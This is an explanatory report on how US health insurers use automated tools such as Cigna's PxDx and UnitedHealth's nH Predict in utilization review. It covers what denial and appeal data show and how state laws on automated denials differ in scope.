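# Laws restricting automated utilization review and what they teach about governing AI agents

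## How insurers review care and where software enters the decision

Utilization review is an insurer's assessment of whether care is medically necessary. Health insurers in the United States do it before, during and after treatment, and when they deny coverage, the patient usually has to pay, appeal or go without. Insurers have long used software for parts of this work. Newer tools can forecast how long a patient will need care or summarize a medical file, and patients have sued over denials that involved these tools. Regulators have begun to set limits. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, reported in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that seven states had passed laws on automation in this field by December 2025.

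People who write rules for AI agents face many of the same choices about who must decide and who may check. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as sending payments or changing records. Most software in utilization review only sorts a request, scores it or drafts a document, and a person or another program acts on the result.

### One request, from the order to the appeal

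Suppose a 79-year-old woman has had surgery for a broken hip. She cannot yet walk safely, so her hospital physician orders a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides short-term nursing and therapy. She has Medicare Advantage, which is Medicare coverage from a private insurer under contract with the federal government. Her plan almost certainly requires prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve the service in advance. The health policy organization KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) that 95 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees are in plans with this requirement for nursing-facility stays. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023.

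According to slides from the American Hospital Association (AHA), hospital staff usually start by checking websites or phoning the insurer to find out what the plan requires. They then estimate the criteria, pull material from the electronic record by hand, and send it on the plan's own form by fax, mail or web portal. A 2024 federal rule, which takes effect during 2026 and 2027, moves much of this exchange into the record systems.

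At intake the insurer, or often a contractor, turns the submission into usable data and puts it in a queue. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for this kind of stay and found that one contractor, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary naviHealth, had processed half of them.

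The insurer or contractor then compares the file with the coverage criteria, such as a need for daily skilled nursing or therapy. If the file meets the criteria, the plan approves the stay. If it does not, the plan can ask for more documents, approve less care than the doctor ordered, or deny the stay. Approving ten days of care when the doctor ordered twenty is a partial denial. The term "adverse determination" covers both partial and full denials.

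Before the plan denies the stay as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision, according to *Medicare Advantage appeals process explained*, a guide from the American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology. The guide adds that the reviewer need not share the treating doctor's specialty. Since January 2026, the plan has had seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. It then sends a notice with its reasons. In June 2024, the 19 companies in the inspector general's review denied 12 percent of nursing-facility requests, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent across companies.

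The patient, her representative or her doctor now has 65 days to ask the plan to reconsider, the first of five levels of Medicare appeal, according to the news outlet WTOP (2025). If the plan upholds its denial, an outside body called the independent review entity can take up the case. Few cases get that far, because patients and providers appealed only 18 percent of the nursing-facility denials and the plans themselves reversed 95 percent of those. KFF points out that plans have a reason to reverse their own denials, since a reversal by the outside reviewer counts against a plan's star rating, the federal quality score. An initial denial delayed post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, by five to six days on average, and many enrollees owe a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait.

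After approving a stay, the insurer keeps checking whether the patient still needs to be in the facility, a process called concurrent review. If it decides to stop paying, she can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, a contractor that Medicare engages to hear such cases. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) relays the account of a nursing-home owner, also board chair of the industry's trade association, who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time." He has an obvious interest in longer stays. Still, his account illustrates how a successful appeal lasts only until the insurer's next decision, a limit that a single approval rate does not show.

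Retrospective review takes place after the patient has been treated and the facility has sent its bill. The insurer decides whether to pay and how much, so any dispute is over money.

An insurer issues an administrative denial, which involves no judgment about the patient's health, when the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside its network or the request is incomplete. A medical-necessity denial means that the care did not meet the standard, set by the plan or by law, for covering that treatment for that patient. Most of the restrictions on software apply only to medical-necessity denials. The two types can be hard to separate, because a missing therapy note can make a request incomplete or make the patient look well enough to go home.

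### What the software does

The oldest and most common tools are fixed rules. A programmer writes if-then statements (if the patient has this diagnosis, approve this test), and the software checks the codes on the request against them. In the programs that MACPAC studied, such rules approve requests that match and refer the rest to a person. Insurers can also use fixed rules for denials. The best-known example is PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to match procedure codes to diagnosis codes.

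A simple rule can still be unsafe. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort whose doctor requests a scan. The insurer covers the scan if the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2 percent. The most likely cause is acid reflux or a similar complaint, at 52 percent. Muscle pain has a probability of 18 percent, and three dangerous conditions share the remaining 30. The patient's overall risk is the probability of each cause multiplied by the risk it carries, added up over all five causes. Reflux and muscle pain each carry a risk of 0.1 percent, so together they contribute 0.07 percentage points. A sudden loss of blood flow to the heart contributes 2.7 points (18 percent probability, 15 percent risk), a clot in the lung 0.8 points (8 percent probability, 10 percent risk) and a tear in the aorta 2 points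 (4 percent probability, 50 percent risk). The total is about 5.6 percent, which is above the threshold. But the request form has room for only one diagnosis code. If that code is for the most likely diagnosis, a rule based on it ignores the other causes, which have a combined probability of 48 percent. The rule assigns the patient a risk of 0.1 percent, and the insurer denies the scan even though the software has no bug.

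Predictive models use data from past patients. For nursing-home stays, a model such as naviHealth's nH Predict uses a patient's age, diagnosis and living situation to estimate how many days they will need. Its estimate is a recommendation, and the model does not itself issue denials, but the insurer can use the predicted discharge date to decide when to review the case again or when to stop paying. Whether staff treat the date as a forecast or a deadline depends on the insurer. Other predictive tools route each request to a suitable reviewer, such as a pharmacist for a drug request.

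Language models extract facts from clinical notes, make faxed pages searchable, summarize files for reviewers and draft letters explaining denials. One state gives its caseworkers a chatbot that answers questions about the long-term care manual. These tools at most make recommendations, but a recommendation can strongly influence the decision. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that a machine-written summary gives the reviewer a preconceived answer before she has opened the record.

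The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed consistently said that software never denies care by itself on grounds of medical necessity. One state reported automatic denials for administrative reasons, with the provider receiving the reason and instructions for resubmitting. These are the organizations' own accounts, and MACPAC found no state that routinely checks how its plans use automation.

The broadest figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state insurance regulators coordinate. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that sixteen states surveyed 93 companies between late 2024 and January 2025, and that 84 percent said they used AI or machine learning. The figure describes large insurers, because the states chose companies with more than $250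 million in premiums or a significant share of a market. It covers any use in the business, including marketing and fraud detection. The survey did not count ordinary fixed rules as AI, so the share of insurers using software of some kind is probably higher. The questions concerned major medical and student policies, so they exclude the woman with the broken hip and everyone else in Medicare Advantage.

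The counts are smaller for prior authorization. In a memo titled *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner reports that 52 of 76 companies selling individual policies were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and nine to review them for denial (Humphreys, 2025). Those nine are consistent with what MACPAC heard, since a company can use a model to pick out likely denials and still have a physician sign them.

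### Who regulates which coverage

One insurer can process requests under several bodies of law on the same day. The table follows KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), with details on Medicaid from MACPAC. CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. ERISA is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the federal law on private employers' benefit plans.

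| Coverage | Who pays for care | Who regulates the review | What protects the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Private insurers under federal contract | CMS | A health professional reviews medical-necessity denials; appeal to the plan, then to an independent entity |
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government | CMS | Medicare's own appeals; prior authorization is rare, though a pilot called WISeR is testing AI review in six states |
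| Medicaid | States and the federal government, often through managed care plans | State Medicaid agencies, under CMS rules | In managed care, "an individual" with expertise must make denials, and plans must hear appeals; no matching expertise rule where the state pays providers directly |
| State-regulated insurance | Insurers, under individual and employer policies | State insurance departments, above a federal minimum | Appeal to the insurer, then external review; some states add rules on AI |
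| Self-funded plans | Employers, from their own money | US Department of Labor, under ERISA | "Full and fair" review, appeal to the plan, then external review |

The last row matters because most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, which ERISA largely exempts from state insurance law. The Labor Department has not yet interpreted what "full and fair" requires of an AI tool.

### The arguments over review and its automation

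Insurers defend utilization review as a check on spending. MACPAC cites estimates of waste in American health care that range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, and reports that some studies found prior authorization lowered costs without hurting quality. Prior authorization can also help patients by preventing some duplicate or even harmful care, as Georgetown CHIR, a university center on health insurance, acknowledges in a fact sheet.

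MedPAC (2024), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, found that 95 percent of Medicare Advantage requests in 2021 ended in full approval. Plans reversed themselves in 80 percent of appeals. When they upheld a denial, the independent reviewer agreed with them most of the time. That is evidence in the plans' favor, although the disputes that reached the reviewer were presumably their strongest.

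The 95 percent approval rate also makes the paperwork hard to defend. Plans made nearly 53 million of these determinations in 2024, and in the great majority, the doctor's office did the work and the patient waited for a request that was then approved. Mello and colleagues see the best case for automation here, because software could approve clear requests immediately and leave clinicians time for the difficult ones. The gains in speed could be large. MACPAC relays that UnitedHealth Group reported a median approval time of 29 seconds for some automated requests. It also cites a case study in which a language model cut the time needed to draft a request letter for orthopedic surgery from one or two hours to ten minutes. The first figure is self-reported, and the second comes from a single case report. One Medicaid plan told MACPAC that it might struggle to meet decision deadlines without further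 automation.

InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* reports that in an American Medical Association survey, 93 percent of doctors said prior authorization delayed necessary care, and 29 percent said it had seriously harmed a patient, with consequences such as a hospital stay, lasting injury or death. In comments to the NAIC (2025), insurers asked regulators to stop citing the survey because it records physicians' opinions. They have a point about the method, and doctors also have a stake in the results because they handle the paperwork. But patients report harm too. Slides by Carroll (2025) for the medical association cite a KFF survey in which 24 percent of people with a denied claim said they could not get the recommended care and another 24 percent said their health had declined.

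Automation could make this worse in ways that have little to do with a model's accuracy. When a review costs almost nothing, an insurer may review more. The blog Healthcare Economist (2026) describes the cost of each request falling while the number of exchanges rises, and quotes a provider whose queue keeps growing because "bots don’t get tired of asking questions." Hospitals and patients have their own tools for writing requests and appeals, which add to the volume. A model that learns from an insurer's past denials can also repeat the bad ones. Software can also repeat a single mistake across many cases. A patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm led to denials for large numbers of people. No study has compared the rates of wrongful denials with and without automation, so how far automation changes them is unknown.

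## What two automated systems did and how often denials were wrong

Much of the public argument over automated denials concerns two systems. Cigna's PxDx checks bills for inexpensive tests and treatments after patients have had them. UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need costly care, and the insurer uses the forecast while the patient is still in the facility.

### PxDx, a code check with a doctor's signature

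A March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," used a list of tests and procedures, each paired with the illnesses for which the company would accept it. The software compared the procedure and diagnosis codes on each bill. If they matched the list, Cigna could pay the claim automatically. If they didn't, the software flagged the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff. The medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took ten seconds.

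The figures come from internal Cigna documents. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. ProPublica could not determine how many of the claims that went through PxDx were paid, so these figures do not give a denial rate.

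The speed changed which claims were worth denying. In the ordinary process, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for a cheap test therefore made more sense than denying it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, having until then paid for every such test without review. Its staff projected more than 17,800 denials a year and savings of about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than $135, so the change saved money only because a PxDx denial cost almost nothing.

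A pair of codes also leaves out why a doctor ordered a test or treatment. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have documented. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

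Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. The last point is fair, since these patients faced a bill rather than a refusal of treatment. On whether doctors examined the claims, the evidence favors ProPublica. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases. He said this while defending the system, arguing that it blocked payment for unneeded or even harmful care and that manual review would add expense. In a court filing, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company "had a right to deny."

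In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it had used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Computer scientists would call any fixed comparison of two codes an algorithm, but a company can still dispute the term in court, so a law that uses the term needs to define it.

Patients may not know whether the system handled their claims. Two of the four people then suing believed that PxDx had denied theirs, but Cigna said its records showed that it denied one claim because the patient's plan excluded the service and the other because the patient's medical records had never arrived.

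### nH Predict, a forecast of the patient's stay

Besides length of stay, nH Predict estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and how likely she is to return to the hospital. It also reports where similar patients went after discharge. This description comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company filed in February in a lawsuit over the tool.

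The patients and families who brought that lawsuit say the forecast determines coverage. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they allege that the company does not let employees depart from the tool's recommendations and disciplines or fires those who do. In most of their cases, the plan stopped paying after about 8 to 19 days, and it refused one patient any post-acute care. Stays of that length do not by themselves show that the tool determined coverage. One provider told McKnight's Long-Term Care News it was "well known" in the industry that Medicare Advantage residents stay between seven and 20 days.

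UnitedHealth describes a process in which clinicians make every decision. Its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,300 clinicians. Roughly 2,000 of them are care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, with 460 working on prior authorization and 1,500 on continued stays. Coordinators can approve care, but only medical directors can deny it. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at the company. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

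There is about one medical director for every 16 coordinators. The filing doesn't give caseloads or minutes per case, so nobody can compare these reviews with the 1.2 seconds at Cigna.

Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the dispute. UnitedHealth's relies on declarations from its own witnesses, and in early 2026 the plaintiffs were still asking for the disciplinary records that might support theirs. But UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary, although it says each coordinator remains responsible for the schedule. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did before then.

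### How the date of a review can lead to a denial

Each review during a stay is an occasion to stop paying, so whoever or whatever sets the dates affects how many denials there are.

Suppose the woman with the broken hip needs 21 days in the nursing facility, and each review before then carries a 5 percent chance that a medical director will wrongly end her coverage. If the coordinator schedules one review during the stay, her risk of a wrongful denial is 5 percent. Now suppose the software forecasts an 11-day stay, and the coordinator reviews the case on day 11 and every three days after that. She now faces four reviews before she is ready to leave, on days 11, 14, 17 and 20. Her chance of getting through all four is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81.5 percent, so her risk rises to 18.5 percent even though a physician makes every denial.

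The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the four reviews as independent. A director who approved the stay on day 14 may be more likely to approve it again on day 17, which would lower the total. But the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures, and the effect can occur even with a good model. If a forecast is the median for similar patients, half of them will need care for longer than it predicts. A coordinator who schedules the first review for the predicted date will review that half while they still need care.

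UnitedHealth has reasonable answers to some of this. Medicare requires periodic assessments in nursing facilities, so some schedule would exist without the software. A coordinator who finds that the patient still needs care can extend the stay. An early estimate also gives her time to arrange home care or safety equipment. Even so, a law that only forbids software to make denials would not cover this use of it. The forecast may also influence the reviewer's judgment through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one should question it.

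Few figures exist on how often insurers end coverage of a stay, lose the appeal and then try again. In *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a 2026 release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, two senators asked the three largest insurers for these figures, including the time between a patient's successful appeal and the next notice that coverage would end.

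### What investigators found in the insurers' files

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how the same three insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, handled requests for post-acute care between 2019 and 2022. It drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the insurers, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of these requests in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case cite a 2019 rate of 8.7 percent from the same investigation, so the rise was more than a return to the pre-pandemic level.

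UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its review during those years. In early 2021 it tested a model for authorizing requests automatically. According to an internal committee's minutes, requests were handled faster, but there was also "an increase in adverse determination rate" because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The extra denials may have been correct, as the minutes suggest, or the model may have led reviewers to refuse care that patients needed. Only reviewing the patients' files again could show which explanation is right.

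The staff also found a naviHealth presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict" to work out the best placement for a patient still in the hospital. That fits UnitedHealth's implied admission that coordinators once used the tool in prior authorization.

The link between software and denials was less clear at the other two insurers. CVS began using AI in 2021 to reduce spending on nursing facilities, but its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. Instead, it required approval for more care, and the number of requests it reviewed grew by 57.5 percent while enrollment grew by about 40 percent. When CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals," it found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought should be denied. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which cost more than other post-acute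 facilities, was 54 percent higher in 2022 than in 2020. The rate rose after the company held training sessions for its reviewers. The subcommittee's staff found no evidence showing how much Humana used software to deny requests.

One party's staff wrote the report, but its main figures come from the companies' own data. The figures are strong evidence that denials of post-acute care rose at UnitedHealthcare, but weak evidence that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover requests for admission, whereas UnitedHealth says it now uses the tool only during stays. They also do not show how many denials were mistakes.

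### A sample of denials, and the later audits

The inspector general of the federal health department tried to measure mistakes directly in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. They found that 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In a second sample, of 250 denied payments, 18 percent had met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that stays in post-acute facilities were among the services often involved.

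This is the best available method because the reviewers chose cases at random instead of waiting for patients to complain. But the sample is small and covers a single week. It also predates naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare, which began in July 2019, so it cannot measure nH Predict's effect there.

In June 2026, the inspector general published two more audits, which examined requests from June 2024. They covered 19 companies with 29.3 million enrollees, about 86 percent of the Medicare Advantage total, according to PALTmed (2026). The audits compare rates of denial and reversal, so they measure something different from the 2022 sample. The table uses KFF's summary of both audits. The last column multiplies the share of denials that patients appealed by the share of those appeals that succeeded.

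| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned per 100 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 |

The largest insurers often had the highest denial rates. For long-term care hospitals, MedCity News (2026) reports denial rates of 80 percent at CVS Health, 72 percent at Humana and 71 percent at UnitedHealth Group, compared with 42 percent at the other companies. The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, has the same finding in its title. Humana's denial rate for nursing facilities was 6.3 percent in 2022 and 13.5 percent in June 2024, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, although the second figure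 covers only one month.

HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for admission to nursing facilities, compared with 11 percent where insurers did the review themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials. If UnitedHealth's account is right, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission decisions more than a year before these requests, so the figures are evidence about naviHealth's reviewers and procedures, not about the tool.

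UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Whether a patient was admitted after a denial therefore depended largely on whether anyone appealed.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest national figures, which cover every kind of service. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent, up from 6.4 percent in 2023. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

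Patients appeal about 11.5 of every 100 denials. Insurers reverse 9.3 of those and uphold 2.2. The other 88.5 stand without further review, so the overturn rate of about four in five on appeal doesn't show how many of those denials were wrong.

Treat every reversal as a mistake and every upheld denial as correct. The error rate for all denials is then

E = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × u)

where u is the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The result depends almost entirely on u:

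| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (u) | Wrong denials per 100 (E) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3 |
| 5% | 13.7 |
| 25% | 31.4 |
| 80.7%, the same as for appealed denials | 80.7 |
| 100% | 97.8 |

The same overturn rate is compatible with an error rate of 9 percent or 98 percent. The error rate in the second row is close to the inspector general's 13 percent, but that figure comes from a 2019 sample and a different test of error, so the similarity does not establish that u is 5 percent.

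We might expect u to be lower than the overturn rate, because doctors have little time and presumably appeal the cases they are most likely to win. But patients may also abandon good cases because they are too ill to appeal or the bill is small. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the 300,000 denials in 2022, about 285,000 went unchallenged. Van Terheyden's experience suggests that some of those patients would have won on appeal.

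The appealed cases do not reliably measure error either. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right to deny it at the time. Insurers may also reverse denials to protect their star ratings. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did with the vitamin D test.

An insurer could also lower its overturn rate without becoming more accurate. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff did not report that the company used such a model. An insurer that did could approve the requests most likely to end in a successful appeal and deny the rest. Its overturn rate would then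 fall even if the remaining denials were wrong just as often.

Denial rates can also mislead, because insurers differ in how much care they review. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent, the highest and lowest rates among the large insurers that KFF compared. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per enrollee and Elevance 3.0, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees. Centene, which received 2.9 requests per enrollee and denied 12.3 percent of them, issued about 36. A regulator who ranked these insurers by denial rate alone would put UnitedHealth first, even though Centene issued nearly three times as many denials per enrollee.

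## Choosing which decisions and which insurers the rule covers

A state that wants to limit automated denials has to decide what counts as a denial, which software the limit covers and which companies must obey it. *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from RISE, a company that runs conferences for health insurers, lists more than a dozen states with such laws.

The table compares six of them. The wording comes from Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568* and the act the Texas Legislature passed in 2025. The Iowa and Utah entries instead follow the summaries in National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

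| State | Decisions the limit covers | Software the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Decisions to "deny, delay, or modify" care, in prior authorization | AI, meaning machine learning; also "algorithms," which the act leaves undefined |
| Iowa | Decisions to deny, delay or downgrade a prior authorization request | AI-based algorithms and systems |
| Texas | Findings that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, or is experimental | Algorithms that use "data-based analytics" to make or suggest decisions |
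| Colorado | Denials of coverage based at least partly on medical necessity | AI systems, as another Colorado statute defines them |
| Utah | Adverse prior authorization decisions based on clinical or medical necessity | Recommendations from "any other source" than the reviewer's own judgment |
| Illinois (from 2028) | Payment of a claim at a lower level | "any algorithm or other automated process, system, or tool" |

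### Denials, delays and smaller approvals

Suppose a 60-year-old man with a state-regulated policy breaks his hip. His doctor orders 20 days in a nursing facility, and the insurer's software approves ten. In Texas, the insurer could argue that it had never found the other ten days unnecessary, because it had not yet decided about them. On the eleventh day the man would have no coverage for the facility, and by the insurer's reasoning the law would never have applied to the software. A court might reject that argument. It would be much weaker under Washington's law, which uses the word "modify," or Iowa's, which uses "downgrade."

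Washington also lets patients appeal when the insurer approves a less intensive service than the doctor requested, such as therapy at home instead of a stay in a nursing facility. But the act requires a licensed clinician only for decisions to "deny" a request for lack of medical necessity, while its ban on AI as the sole means covers decisions to "deny, delay, or modify." So an employee with no clinical license could apparently shorten the man's stay on the software's advice. Iowa avoids this gap by requiring a qualified reviewer for downgrades as well as denials.

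Some payment reductions never affect the patient's care. An insurer "downcodes" a claim when it pays the bill under a cheaper code than the doctor submitted. The doctor's practice absorbs the loss, as Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026) explains. A law about denials would not cover downcoding, because the insurer has accepted that the care was necessary. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding based on an automated tool alone, without reviewing the patient's record. The Illinois act prohibits tools that bypass the information the doctor sent with the bill.

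### Administrative denials and automatic approvals

KFF notes that state laws do not necessarily cover administrative denials. This limit makes sense because a physician knows no more than a clerk about whether a policy has lapsed, so requiring a physician to check would waste her time.

Because the insurer chooses the label, it can call a denial for a missing therapy note administrative, and no clinician then has to look at the file. Colorado narrows this loophole by covering denials based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Washington requires an insurer that lacks information to ask for it, within one day if the original request was electronic. A drafter could combine the two approaches by letting software issue denials for lapsed policies and excluded services, but treating a denial for missing clinical records as a medical-necessity denial.

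It is easier to decide how the rule should treat approvals. Washington allows algorithms to "process and approve" requests, Colorado permits "expedited approvals," and Iowa lets AI do the initial review. A wrong approval can waste money and occasionally exposes a patient to needless treatment, but it doesn't leave anyone without care. Since insurers approve the great majority of requests, a ban on automatic approvals would delay care for far more patients than it protected. The exemption should cover only approvals of everything the doctor asked for. Otherwise the insurer could use it for partial approvals, such as the man's ten days.

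### Naming the software

Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies that "use data to train statistical models." That definition covers a forecasting tool such as nH Predict, but probably not a fixed list of codes such as Cigna's PxDx. Cigna already makes this distinction. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, a company spokesperson says its process for denying claims "is not powered by AI."

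The Washington act has a second rule, which forbids using "algorithms" without human review to deny care for lack of medical necessity. PxDx would ordinarily count as an algorithm, but the rule appears in a section on prior authorization, and PxDx checked bills after treatment. An insurer running a system like PxDx in Washington today would therefore have a strong argument that neither rule applied.

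The Texas act would be more likely to cover Cigna's matching of two codes. Its definition of an adverse determination includes care already provided, and it defines an algorithm as any "computerized procedure consisting of a set of steps." Cigna could still argue that the matching is not "data-based analytics," a phrase the act does not define.

A definition this broad covers much harmless office software, so Texas exempts "administrative support" and fraud detection. The act does not define administrative support either, so an insurer might apply the term to a language model's summary of a patient's file, even if the summary led the reviewer to deny the care.

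The scope of the Texas ban also depends on what it means to "make" a denial. An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* barred the use of an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The final act bars using one to "make, wholly or partly," a denial. It is unclear whether software has partly made a denial if it recommends one and a physician adopts it. The word "partly" suggests that it has, but the legislature's removal of "suggest" and "recommend" points the other way. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes the law as a ban on automated denials "without human oversight." The ban contains no exception for human oversight, so insurers and patients' advocates may disagree about what it allows until a regulator or court decides.

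Arizona and Utah have rules that don't depend on a definition of AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) explains that Arizona requires a health care provider to review each case independently before a denial and prohibits sole reliance on "any other source." Utah's 2026 law has similar wording. PxDx would count as another source under these rules, regardless of how Cigna described it.

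Arizona's neutral wording suits a sole-basis ban, but for audits and disclosure a statute has to name the tools, because a regulator cannot inspect "any other source" and an insurer cannot report its use of one. California's *SB 1120* names any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool," which covers fixed rules as well as trained models. A drafter can use Arizona's wording to restrict how decisions are made and California's to define which tools are subject to audits and disclosure.

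### Binding the contractors

A rule that applied only to insurers would miss the reviews done by contractors such as naviHealth. Washington's act applies to an insurer that "contracts with or otherwise works through" a company using AI. It also covers benefit managers, which run parts of a plan for an insurer, whether their contract is direct or indirect. If it covered only direct contracts, an insurer's contractor could hand the work to a subcontractor that the law didn't reach.

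California's duties extend to insurers that delegate reviews to medical groups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Texas regulates the "utilization review agent," so the duty falls on the company that does the review.

Colorado's law instead lists the organizations it covers, including managed care entities and pharmacy benefit managers, which administer drug coverage. RISE calls it the broadest of the 2026 laws. But the law's ban on denials based solely on AI refers to "a carrier's denial of coverage," and some of the listed organizations may not be carriers. Those organizations would still have to keep records and disclose their use of AI, but they could argue that the ban does not apply to them.

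### The people a state law cannot reach

ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. A state can therefore set rules for a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. But ERISA also bars states from treating an employer's own plan as an insurance company. A self-funded plan involves no insurance policy for the state to regulate, so the exception does not apply.

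An employer that self-funds its health plan usually still hires an insurer to process the claims. Two neighbors can therefore have cards from the same insurer and have their requests reviewed by the same software, while state law protects only one of them. KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws that relate to claims review in self-funded plans. The Illinois downcoding act exempts those plans.

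Medicare Advantage is outside state control for a separate reason. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for these plans supersede all state laws on them except those on licensing and solvency, so state rules on how insurers review care do not apply. Federal rules do require the plans to consider each patient's circumstances, but a state cannot add its own ban or audit right. The same clause of the Act has affected the patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

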